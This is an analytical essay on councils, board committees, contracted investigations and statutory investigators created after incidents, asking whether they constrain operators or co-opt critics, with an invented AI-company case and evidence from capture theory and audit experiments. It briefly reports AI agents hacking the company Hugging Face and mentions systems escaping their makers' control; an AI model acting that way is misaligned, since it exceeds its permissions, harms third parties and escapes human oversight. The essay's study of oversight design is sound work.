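# Oversight Bodies Created After AI Incidents: Do They Constrain Operators or Co-opt Critics?

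## What these bodies are and how to tell whether they have power

A post-incident oversight body is a council, committee, board, inquiry or investigating team that a company or government sets up, or gives new duties, because of a harmful event. Aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling have had such bodies for decades. Companies and governments now also create them for artificial intelligence (AI), for example after a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a system under test escapes its makers' control. Some of these bodies only find out what happened, others advise on what to change, and a few can stop a product from going on sale. Their members often include people who publicly criticised the organisation before it invited them to join.

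The operator is the organisation under scrutiny, a company or public agency that builds or runs a system such as a chatbot, a reactor or an oil rig. People dispute whether oversight bodies change what operators do. Sceptics suspect that giving critics a seat on a council mostly keeps them busy and polite while the operator carries on as planned.

Co-optation means giving critics a place in an institution that lowers their opposition without giving them matching influence over decisions. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe how this happens to protest movements. The challengers start working with the people they had opposed but gain no new advantages. Soon they are no longer seen as independent, so they lose their legitimacy and with it their political weight.

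Regulatory capture differs from co-optation, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". It happens to regulators, who come to use their legal authority for the industry's benefit, while co-optation happens to critics, who usually have no such authority and instead stop speaking out. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires the industry to intend the result, whereas an operator can invite its critics in good faith and still quiet them without changing its plans.

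Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong when the public would do better to scrap the arrangement or replace it entirely. It seems sensible to think of oversight bodies in the same way, since a council that has lost some of its power may still catch a few mistakes.

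Binding power is the authority to stop, delay or require an action through a decision the operator cannot ignore without breaking the law or a contract. The power to compel evidence is the legal authority, such as subpoena power, to obtain documents, data and testimony from someone unwilling to give them. A body can have either power without the other.

### Five forms

The lightest form of oversight body is the company advisory council, in which an operator invites outside experts to meet its staff and comment on its plans. When OpenAI announced such a council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it described the members' role as "to advise us" and said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

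A committee of the company's board is much closer to power than a group of outside advisers, because directors can replace a chief executive. It is also closer to the people it is supposed to check. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as first set up that May, would be led by the chief executive, Sam Altman, and would make recommendations on safety.

In an outside investigation by contract, the operator lets independent researchers examine an incident under a contract that sets what they may see, for how long, where, and with which tools. The contract may include a redaction right, which lets the operator remove material from the report before publication. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of unpaid work done under such terms at OpenAI's premises after OpenAI's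 agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

After a large disaster, a president, minister or legislature may appoint a commission to examine it, as US presidents did after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The law or order that creates the commission determines how far it can compel evidence. The commission reports to the government and then disbands, leaving others to carry out its recommendations.

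A permanent statutory investigator already exists when an accident happens, so an operator in trouble has no say in its design. Legislation gives the investigator staff, a budget and usually the power to compel evidence, but it typically cannot order anyone to change anything. The usual example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

### Five questions

A body's form is only a rough guide to its power, and the prominence of its members is a weaker one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the testing of AI systems and concludes that taking part in a test confers no authority over it. In a joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and became co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United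 Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran the models. Co-authorship does not show that Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Five questions help to distinguish this kind of recognition from power.

*Who appoints and removes the members?* Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that a board is more independent if it fills its own later vacancies, because a company that keeps choosing members can shift the board's direction over time. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for a substantive decision. But senior management can disband an internal board whenever it likes, so even careful rules on removing individual members do little to protect the board's independence.

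An operator that funds an oversight body directly can use the money as leverage. Meta instead funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes further safeguards for auditors: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing. Evaluators also need a great deal of computing power to test an AI model, often supplied as free credits from a technology company. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but such credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them.

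*What can the members see without the operator's consent?* For most company bodies, very little. An external board depends on public information and what the company chooses to share, and Schuett and colleagues note that the company may withhold information, send it late, or bury the important page in a long document. Documents alone may not be enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data and computing power let auditors test more widely and reach firmer findings, and may make some audits possible even when a company refuses access to its model. A body with no right of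 access has no remedy if an operator shares freely in one investigation and refuses everything in the next.

*Can the members publish without its approval?* SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models before their release, says it has published reports independently of the developers. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a security hole could help the next attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This leaves open who decides what to cut and whether readers can tell that something was cut.

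*What must the operator do when the members object?* It may have no duty at all, or it may have to reply privately, reply publicly with reasons, or pause. Schuett and colleagues note that a contract between a company and an external board can make the board's decisions legally enforceable, but the board cannot physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's, and its power covered content moderation. Other boards had to rely on informal pressure: going public, resigning, or hoping that employees and shareholders would support them.

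### One objection, three councils

An invented case shows how the answers combine. Northgate, an AI company, sells an agent that pays small firms' bills. One night a faulty version pays hundreds of invoices twice, leaving several customers unable to pay their staff. Northgate responds by creating a council of seven outsiders, including two researchers who had been saying for a year that the company's testing was poor. The table gives three versions of that council.

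| | Advisory council | Publishing council | Halting council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | The chief executive, at will | Northgate picks the first members; the council then fills its own seats and can remove a member only for misconduct | Northgate's directors, for fixed terms; they can remove a member only for misconduct |
| Who pays? | Northgate, meeting by meeting | A trust that Northgate funds three years ahead | A trust that Northgate funds three years ahead |
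| What can they see without Northgate's consent? | Nothing | All test results, and the agent itself, to run tests of their own | All test results for any planned release |
| Can they publish without its approval? | No | Yes, though Northgate may strike out customer data and security details | No |
| What must Northgate do when they object? | Listen | Reply in public within two weeks | Hold the release for up to 60 days, unless two-thirds of its directors vote to override |

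In early May the council reviews the next version of the agent, due out on 1 June. The two researchers notice that nobody has tested how it behaves overnight, with no employee watching. The council asks Northgate to wait six weeks and run those tests.

If the council is advisory, the objection goes into the minutes, and Northgate thanks the members and releases the agent on 1 June. A member may resign in protest and attract some press, but her confidentiality agreement prevents her from explaining which test was missing, so the coverage is brief and lacks detail. There is also a fair chance that the council would never have raised the objection, because Northgate chooses what it sees and had no particular reason to reveal the missing test.

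The publishing council puts the objection on its website, and Northgate's reply appears within two weeks. The release can still go ahead on 1 June, but by then the bank that carries the payments has read the exchange. An insurer, a reporter and a lawyer who will remember it if customers lose money again may have read it too. The right to publish depends on these other people for its effect. If none of them cares about overnight testing, Northgate can answer with two bland paragraphs and carry on.

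If the halting council raises the same objection, the release stops and the tests get their six weeks. But two-thirds of the directors can override the council and release the agent in June as planned. Because this council cannot publish, customers would not learn that it had objected, and it would have less effect than the publishing council would have had. The five answers therefore do not add up to a single score.

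### What an outcome can prove

Suppose now that Northgate has only the advisory council, and that it postpones the release by six weeks after the members ask for a delay. The members will probably take the credit, and Northgate will probably be glad to give it to them. But Northgate might have delayed anyway, because its engineers had found the overnight problem a week before the meeting or because the bank had insisted on more tests. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the operator did and what it would have done without the body. If the engineers had already moved the date, the council had no effect on the delay.

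Nobody can observe what Northgate would have done without the council, so the evidence has to be indirect. An internal schedule from the day before the meeting that still had the June date would help a lot. So would evidence of how Northgate treated a similar product that the council never reviewed. A press release saying the company listened carefully is close to worthless, because Northgate would have good reason to issue one whether or not the council had changed its decision.

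Influence can also be invisible. Managers who know that the halting council will ask about overnight tests may run them in March. The council then has nothing to object to, and an outsider who counts its vetoes will find none and conclude that it has no power.

Judging whether critics have been co-opted is similarly difficult. Carpenter and Moss, writing about regulatory capture, complain that scholars see an industry benefit from a regulation and infer that the industry arranged it, when coincidence, mistakes or bureaucratic drift could explain the same result. They quote the economist Roger Noll's observation that every public policy redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". A search for overruled critics is about as certain to succeed, because any operator that consults people who disagree with it will reject some of their advice.

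So if Northgate releases its agent on 1 June over the advisory council's objection, that alone does not show co-optation. Northgate may have had a good answer, such as an equivalent test under another name. The same members may have won a more important argument about spending limits in March. And if the two researchers keep criticizing the company as strongly as before, their opposition has not fallen, so they do not meet the definition of co-optation. To show co-optation, an observer would need to know what the critics said before and after they joined, and what they obtained across all the decisions they dealt with.

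A critic who goes quiet may have been co-opted, or she may have seen test results that changed her mind. From outside, the two look the same, and she cannot show anyone the difference while the results stay confidential.

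## Theories of why operators seat their critics, and what each predicts

The idea of co-optation comes largely from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency that began building dams and selling electricity in the rural South in the 1930s. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). This definition leaves open whether the newcomers gain any power, and Selznick thought they sometimes do.

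In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the appearance of authority, and often some of the routine work, but keeps the decisions. It does this when the public doubts its right to act. Local farmers' associations, for example, helped run the TVA's fertiliser programme but did not set its policy. In informal co-optation, the organisation shares actual power, usually quietly, with a group strong enough to damage it. The TVA gave the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby a large say in its farm programme. Under their influence, the agency's agricultural staff went on to oppose public ownership of land around the reservoirs and to side with the farm lobby against other federal agencies.

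In Selznick's account of the TVA, the classic case of co-optation, the operator did change course, but for people who already had influence. This suggests that what critics get from a seat depends on the power they had over the operator just before it invited them. A critic who could only embarrass the operator will probably get a title, while one who could block its funding may get a share of the decisions. One agency is thin evidence for this prediction, and historians have revisited the case. *Power Plays*, a later study of the TVA, re-examines Selznick's book and explains the agency's early years through New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination".

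William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of research on what protest achieves, calls it perhaps the most systematic attempt to measure the success of such groups. Gamson sorted the groups into four outcomes, based on whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages.

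| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Arguments about oversight bodies usually give too little attention to pre-emption, in which an operator adopts its critics' proposals without offering them a seat, perhaps because it does not want them to take the credit. A critic deciding whether to accept a seat should therefore not assume that declining means winning nothing.

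Gamson counted acceptance as a success in its own right, which makes more sense for a trade union that employers had refused to meet than for a safety researcher who wants a safer product. Where a case falls in the grid also depends on when someone assesses it. Giugni recounts the thesis of Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two scholars of American welfare policy, that governments expand relief during unrest and usually withdraw it once the unrest subsides. Tests of this thesis have produced mixed results. If it holds for companies too, a reform made in the month after an accident may look like a full response but turn out to be co-optation three years later.

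*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways American officials involved residents in public programmes, from manipulation, the lowest of eight rungs, to citizen control, the highest. Consultation, the fourth rung, is a sham unless something else makes officials take residents' views into account, according to the Connection Newspapers reprint. On the fifth rung, placation, officials might put a few handpicked people on a board, who may advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens can negotiate trade-offs only from the sixth rung, partnership, upward. On the top two rungs, they hold most of the seats or manage the programme outright.

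Northgate's advisory council, in the invented case above, is placation. The halting council is somewhere between placation and partnership, since the directors can override it. The publishing council is harder to place, because the ladder measures the power to decide, and this council's influence depends on how banks and reporters use its objections. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. It also suits housing policy better than technical safety, where a panel with full control but no competent engineers could easily make things worse.

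All three accounts of co-optation predict much the same behavior from an operator that wants to quiet its critics. It will create seats when it feels threatened, keep the decisions to itself and make changes that place little burden on it, while the members' opposition fades.

### Capture, and the evidence from AI policy

Theories of capture try to explain how an industry can turn a regulator's authority to its own use. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which works "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea. According to ProMarket (2021), a few producers with much at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers with little at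 stake each. The producers lobby, pay for campaigns and offer officials jobs later on.

Stigler overstated his case, as another ProMarket essay argues. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a milder version from Sam Peltzman, who accepts that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it far more easily than a small one. A large firm can therefore gain from a safety rule without having captured the regulator.

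Stigler's kind of capture works through material interests. Engstrom (2013) contrasts it with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to adopt its way of thinking. Cognitive capture seems the more likely danger for a company council. A member who spends two years among an operator's engineers may come to share their sense of which risks are normal, without receiving any favours or seeing any new test results.

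Overseers can also lose control because they have too much to read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency writes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The agency must by law consider everything that interested parties send it, but the law does not require them to be brief. Companies with enough lawyers and scientists can keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions for as long as the process lasts. Public interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when companies are only trying to be thorough.

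The same thing could easily happen to a council of part-time members who receive 900 pages two days before a meeting, but their failure would not prove bad faith. Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard of proof for capture, which most accusations fail to meet. The accuser must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift, acted to produce it, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

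The first step is already difficult with AI. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 different goals that experts gave for regulating general-purpose AI. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such AI. Most interviewees worried about the industry's influence but did not think it had captured US policy yet. They also feared weak or absent rules more than strict rules that would keep out competitors.

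Experts described agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. They brought up information management in nine, mostly withholding facts about AI systems and their training data. They mentioned the flooding with information that Wagner describes in only one. So at that time, an AI company's overseers were more likely to complain of too little information than too much.

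Wei and colleagues also list seats on advisory boards among the ways that companies promote academics who share their views. One former congressional staffer told them that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs happen to suit them, without needing to pay anyone to change their mind. A board chosen this way would favor the company from the start, without any of its members having been co-opted. Giving seats to known opponents is a different policy. None of the experts suggested that companies were trying to shape the governance structures of AI regulation at the time.

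These interviews describe early 2024, when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Later work is harsher. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles published around large international AI events for the methods companies use to control the narrative and influence policy. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies try these methods, but Carpenter and Moss's last step requires a measure of how often they succeed, which a catalogue of methods does not provide.

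*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they don't understand AI ask for help from those who do, mostly the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also try to sway an AI regulator, since AI threatens their interests. Members of a council of critics may likewise have employers, funders and rivalries that could sway their advice, so an operator that rejects it is not always putting profit ahead of safety.

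### How a seat can constrain the operator

The case for joining holds even if the operator acts out of self-interest. After the double payments, Northgate promises its customers that it will test more carefully. They have no reason to believe this, because Northgate could break the promise next month without penalty. To keep them, Northgate accepts a real constraint. It gives outsiders the right to hold up a release and makes that right hard to take back, so customers have a reason to believe the promise.

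Seating critics gives an operator credibility only if people trust those critics. Holdo and Bengtsson discuss why elites sometimes prefer not to co-opt their opponents. One plausible reason is that a critic discredited by co-optation cannot vouch for anyone. A company that wants its council's approval to reassure an insurer must sometimes let the council withhold that approval.

A council can also tell managers something they did not know. Bad news tends to get milder as it passes up an organisation, and an outsider's question about how the agent behaves overnight may reach the chief executive before an engineer's memo does. The council needs no power over the operator in this case, because the operator wants the information. Wagner proposes citizen and science advisory panels as one remedy for information capture, since they can give an agency a wider range of information when most of what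 it receives comes from a single interest.

Sometimes people inside the organisation already know about the problem but have lost the argument over it. Suppose Northgate's testers asked for overnight tests in February and the finance department refused to pay for them. When the council asks in May why there were no overnight tests, the testers can reopen the matter in front of the chief executive. Theories of co-optation tend to treat the operator as one actor with one interest, so they leave out this kind of influence by the council. It is also very hard to see from outside, because the testers will have written the proposal and may get the credit.

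Finally, public advice makes some decisions legally riskier. If the council has warned in print that the agent needs overnight tests, and the agent then empties a customer's account at three in the morning, Northgate will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Managers who think ahead will consider this before the release. The effect is weaker where the advice is secret or the harm would be too diffuse to trace to the decision.

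Selznick's own theory allows for such effects. In Betz's summary, leaders have to make concessions to win consent, so control and consent become inseparable. Even a cynical operator may have to keep making concessions to retain its council's goodwill.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain when operators must concede more to the critics they seat. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when managers believe the speaker might leave. Council members who could resign and explain why are therefore harder to ignore than members who would still be bound to silence by confidentiality agreements.

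But Hirschman also described how voice can fail. Some officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration and became its accepted dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it, while the dissenters could feel that they had done their duty. As the policy got worse, the argument for staying seemed stronger, because somebody had to prevent something even worse. The effect was close to co-optation, though nobody intended it.

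### When joining makes things worse: a worked illustration

Co-optation and influence theories can both be true of the same seat. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

One of Northgate's critics is campaigning for a law that would require independent tests of every payment agent. We give this law a safety value of 100. If she stays off the council, the campaign has a 0.20 probability of success. If she joins, the campaign loses its best-known voice and the probability falls to 0.12, but she has a 0.30 probability of persuading Northgate to make changes worth 20. A right to publish would raise her probability of persuading Northgate to 0.50, because Northgate would have to answer her in public. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the expected safety gain.

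| Her choice | From the law | From changes at Northgate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Join without a right to publish | 0.12 × 100 = 12 | 0.30 × 20 = 6 | 18 |
| Join with a right to publish | 0.12 × 100 = 12 | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 22 |

Without a right to publish, her seat reduces safety on balance, even though she does influence Northgate. She gives up 8 points of expected value from the law and gains 6 from the company. With a right to publish, she gains 10 and comes out ahead. She breaks even if her probability of winning changes at Northgate is 0.40. If that probability stays at 0.30, joining is worthwhile only if the law's chances fall no lower than 0.14.

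If a hundred critics faced this choice at a hundred companies, each with a separate law at stake, and all joined without publication rights, about 30 would win genuine changes that they could point to. About 12 of the laws would pass, where 20 would have passed otherwise. Nobody could identify the eight laws lost this way, so a survey of council members would show many successes and no sign of the loss.

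The model also suggests which seats a self-interested operator will offer. If each safety improvement costs Northgate money in proportion to its size, Northgate will grant the seat that leads to a total of 18 and refuse the one that leads to 22. An operator that volunteers publication rights either wants the safety gains or badly needs the credibility.

The model leaves out a lot. It counts the law and the company's changes as separate gains, but a law might require the same tests and make her work at Northgate redundant. It doesn't account for time, though changes this summer may be worth more than a law in four years, or less if Northgate abandons them once attention fades. Other campaigners might take her place. She might learn things on the council that make her a better advocate later, or resign so publicly that the law's chances rise above 0.20. Publishing could help the campaign as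 well as the council, but the table keeps the law's probability at 0.12 in both cases.

The result depends most on the fall from 0.20 to 0.12, and there is no good estimate of the real figure. Even the value of outside pressure is uncertain. Giugni describes how the oil company Shell gave up its plan to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea installation, in 1995 after a Greenpeace boycott cut its sales. He then warns that somebody else's intervention may have caused the retreat. Gamson found that disruptive groups succeeded more often, but studies of strikes found that violence was associated with success in France but with failure in Italy.

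### Observations that would separate the theories

The most informative evidence is a decision that goes against the operator's interest. Co-optation theories predict only minor changes, such as a new policy document or a training course. If Northgate cancels a profitable feature because its council objected, and its own plans show that it meant to go ahead, that is evidence against these theories. The absence of such reversals is less informative, because a council that mainly informs managers will produce changes that they come to regard as good business, and these won't be recognizable as reversals.

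Published dissent is easier to find. If a critic objects less often and more gently after she takes a seat, she may have been co-opted, or the operator may have fixed what she objected to. A reasonable test would be to compare her statements on a subject where the operator changed its practice with those on a subject where it did not, since a co-opted critic would go quiet on both.

People tend to read too much into resignations. When most members of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned in 2022, they showed that joining the board had not ended their opposition and that objecting from inside had failed on at least one question that mattered to them. The operator's response is more informative, because a company that drops its plan after a resignation was evidently sensitive to losing its critics. A board without resignations may be effective, or its members may be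 like the dissenters in Lyndon Johnson's administration, who always found a reason to stay.

The worked example depends on whether outside pressure changed, which an operator's records will usually not show. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a dissertation on politics under dictatorship, presents what it calls the first systematic evidence that giving opposition parties political appointments reduces their mobilisation. Dictators can punish those who refuse, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a company council, but the direction is what Selznick would have expected. Testing this for AI would require tracking the public statements, funding and legislative work of the campaigns that members came from, and comparing them with the campaigns of critics who declined a seat or were never offered one. A drop in pressure would support the co-optation theory only if the operator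 had not already done what the campaigners wanted.

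## Experiments and controlled comparisons

Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure an overseer's effect. If researchers randomly choose which of several hundred organisations get a new overseer, the two groups are alike on average at the start, so any large difference that appears later is probably due to the overseer. No AI company is likely to let chance decide whether it has a safety council, so the nearest experiments come from British politics, Indian pollution control and psychology laboratories. Other studies compare American chemical companies that joined a safety programme after a disaster with companies that stayed out. None of this research involved AI, so applying it to an AI company's council is an inference, which is safer for some results than for others.

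### Does appointing a body calm people?

British ministers often respond to a scandal by appointing a public inquiry, and many people suspect they do it to escape blame. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested this suspicion in two online experiments with 474 UK citizens. Participants read an invented news story about a health department that had approved a harmful arthritis drug with the minister's support. In the first experiment, half of them also read that the minister had asked a senior judge to investigate the affair. Everyone then rated how responsible the minister was and whether the minister should resign.

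News of the inquiry had no detectable effect on blame. The p-value was 0.95, meaning that if the news had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 95% of the time. Each group had only about a hundred usable responses, so the experiment could have missed a small reduction in blame, though probably not a large one.

The second experiment examined what happens once an inquiry reports. Participants read the same story, followed by an assessment that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some read it as the judge's conclusions, and others read the same words as a speech in Parliament, given by the minister if favourable and by the leader of the opposition if critical. People blamed the government somewhat less after the favourable assessment (6.97 on a ten-point scale, against 7.69 after the critical one), but the judge swayed them no more than the politicians did.

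Sulitzeanu-Kenan also asked how biased each assessment seemed and turned the answers into a credibility score, where higher means less biased.

| Source of the assessment | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

The judge was clearly more credible than a politician only when he criticised the government. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility and sees the same pattern in the 2003 Hutton Inquiry into the death of the government scientist David Kelly. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence while he was hearing evidence, then ridiculed him when his report largely cleared the government.

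Participants thought the critical assessment more accurate than the favourable one, regardless of who delivered it (6.92 against 5.43 out of ten). A story in which the government looked blameless might have produced different results. The sample also did not represent the British public, and people answered straight after reading, without the months of news coverage that surround a real inquiry.

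If the result carries over to AI, a company that has plainly failed gains little from a council that clears it, because the public will trust the council about as much as it trusts the company's spokesman. This fits the argument that an operator seeking credibility has to let its council withhold approval. But the result also gives some reason to doubt that the public can recognise an independent body, since people seem to have rated the judge's neutrality partly by whether they agreed with him.

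A second suspicion is that ministers appoint inquiries to buy time, so that the public has lost interest by the time the report arrives. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, followed media coverage of 40 British events between 1984 and 2003 and found no difference in how attention faded between events with an inquiry and those without. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because ministers chose which events to investigate. They may well have chosen the ones that would otherwise have stayed in the news longest. If so, inquiries could have shortened coverage without the comparison showing it.

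Both studies measured how the wider public and the media react. A critic on a council is in a different position, because the operator has asked for her opinion. Psychologists use "voice" more narrowly than Hirschman, to mean the chance to state a view to a decision-maker, and they have found that people value it even when it does not change the decision. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, published in 1990, in which students worked towards a performance target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, and the rest could not comment at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

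The chance to speak may make a process seem fairer even to people who don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the chance to speak predicted how fair participants thought the process was, but actually speaking did not.

These experiments are the best evidence for the psychological part of co-optation theory. They suggest that members of Northgate's advisory council could sincerely come to think well of the company's procedures while its release dates stayed the same. An obvious weakness is that students in a laboratory have little at stake and leave when the session ends, whereas a safety researcher may care a great deal about the decision and will be back next month.

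Robert Folger's 1977 experiment gives a reason to expect the calm to wear off. Participants depended on someone else to divide up their pay. Some could say what they thought was fair and others could not, and an unfair division either persisted or improved over time. Folger found that voice could increase frustration as well as satisfaction. This is probably because being invited to speak raises people's hopes, so they are more disappointed when nothing changes. If so, an operator that wants quiet critics would benefit from making occasional concessions. Without them, the critics may become angrier than they were before they joined, and they will also have inside knowledge of the company.

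### Who chooses and pays the watcher

The strongest experiment on the design of oversight took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Factories there that could pollute heavily must have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

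The court that created this system in 1996 had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These rules did not work. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all privately agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples, so at least some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

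Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years. The other half carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
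2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's measurements at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, but they did not know which ones the agency would choose.
4. At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would now depend on how accurate the re-checks showed their readings to be.

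If each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents one reading at each of ten factories has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them re-checked.

The researchers also sent the technical agencies to a random sample of the factories under the old rules to check how honest those audits were. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have attracted attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file such a false report, a fall of about 80%.

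The factories then changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey of every factory found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

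Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the same firm's reports under each. In the same season, a firm reported more truthfully at a factory that could not dismiss it than at one that could. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement in Gujarat, which should worry anyone who judges an oversight body by the reputation of its members.

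Duflo and colleagues introduced all four new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own in the second year. The trial therefore offers only limited support for a reform that copies one part, such as a trust that pays a council's members but lets the company choose them and has nobody check their work.

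The trial also took place under a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. The regulator punished violations surprisingly often when it had evidence of them, and honest auditing provided that evidence. Honest auditors of an AI company, like Northgate's publishing council, would depend on readers who can act on their reports.

The other big difference is that the auditors measured pollution. Each reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second visitor can take it again the following week. Many questions about AI systems have no such number. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model's odd answers amount to deception, a third can add an opinion, but there may be no correct reading to use in deciding whose pay to cut.

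In experiments on conflicts of interest published in 2010, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people to estimate the value of a fictional company after aligning them with either the buyer or the seller. Participants' public estimates favoured their own side. Their private estimates did too, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate, so they apparently believed their public estimates.

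Earlier papers by Bazerman and other colleagues went further, suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues treat their trial as a test of that view, and their results show it is too pessimistic for pollution audits. The two findings are easier to reconcile if some bias is deliberate and some is unconscious. A re-check or a bonus gives an auditor a reason to stop making up readings within the legal limit without taking samples, but an auditor who sincerely believes her own generous judgement doesn't know she has anything to correct.

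A council member deciding whether a company has tested its agent enough is in a position closer to that of the people who valued the fictional company. Promising to pay her for accuracy would probably do little, even if somebody could define accuracy. It would make more sense to prevent the operator from choosing her and to have someone with no tie to the company judge the same evidence separately. This is a practical problem because AI companies often help fund the outsiders who test their models, but the size of the effect in Gujarat is not a forecast for AI.

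### An industry body founded after a disaster

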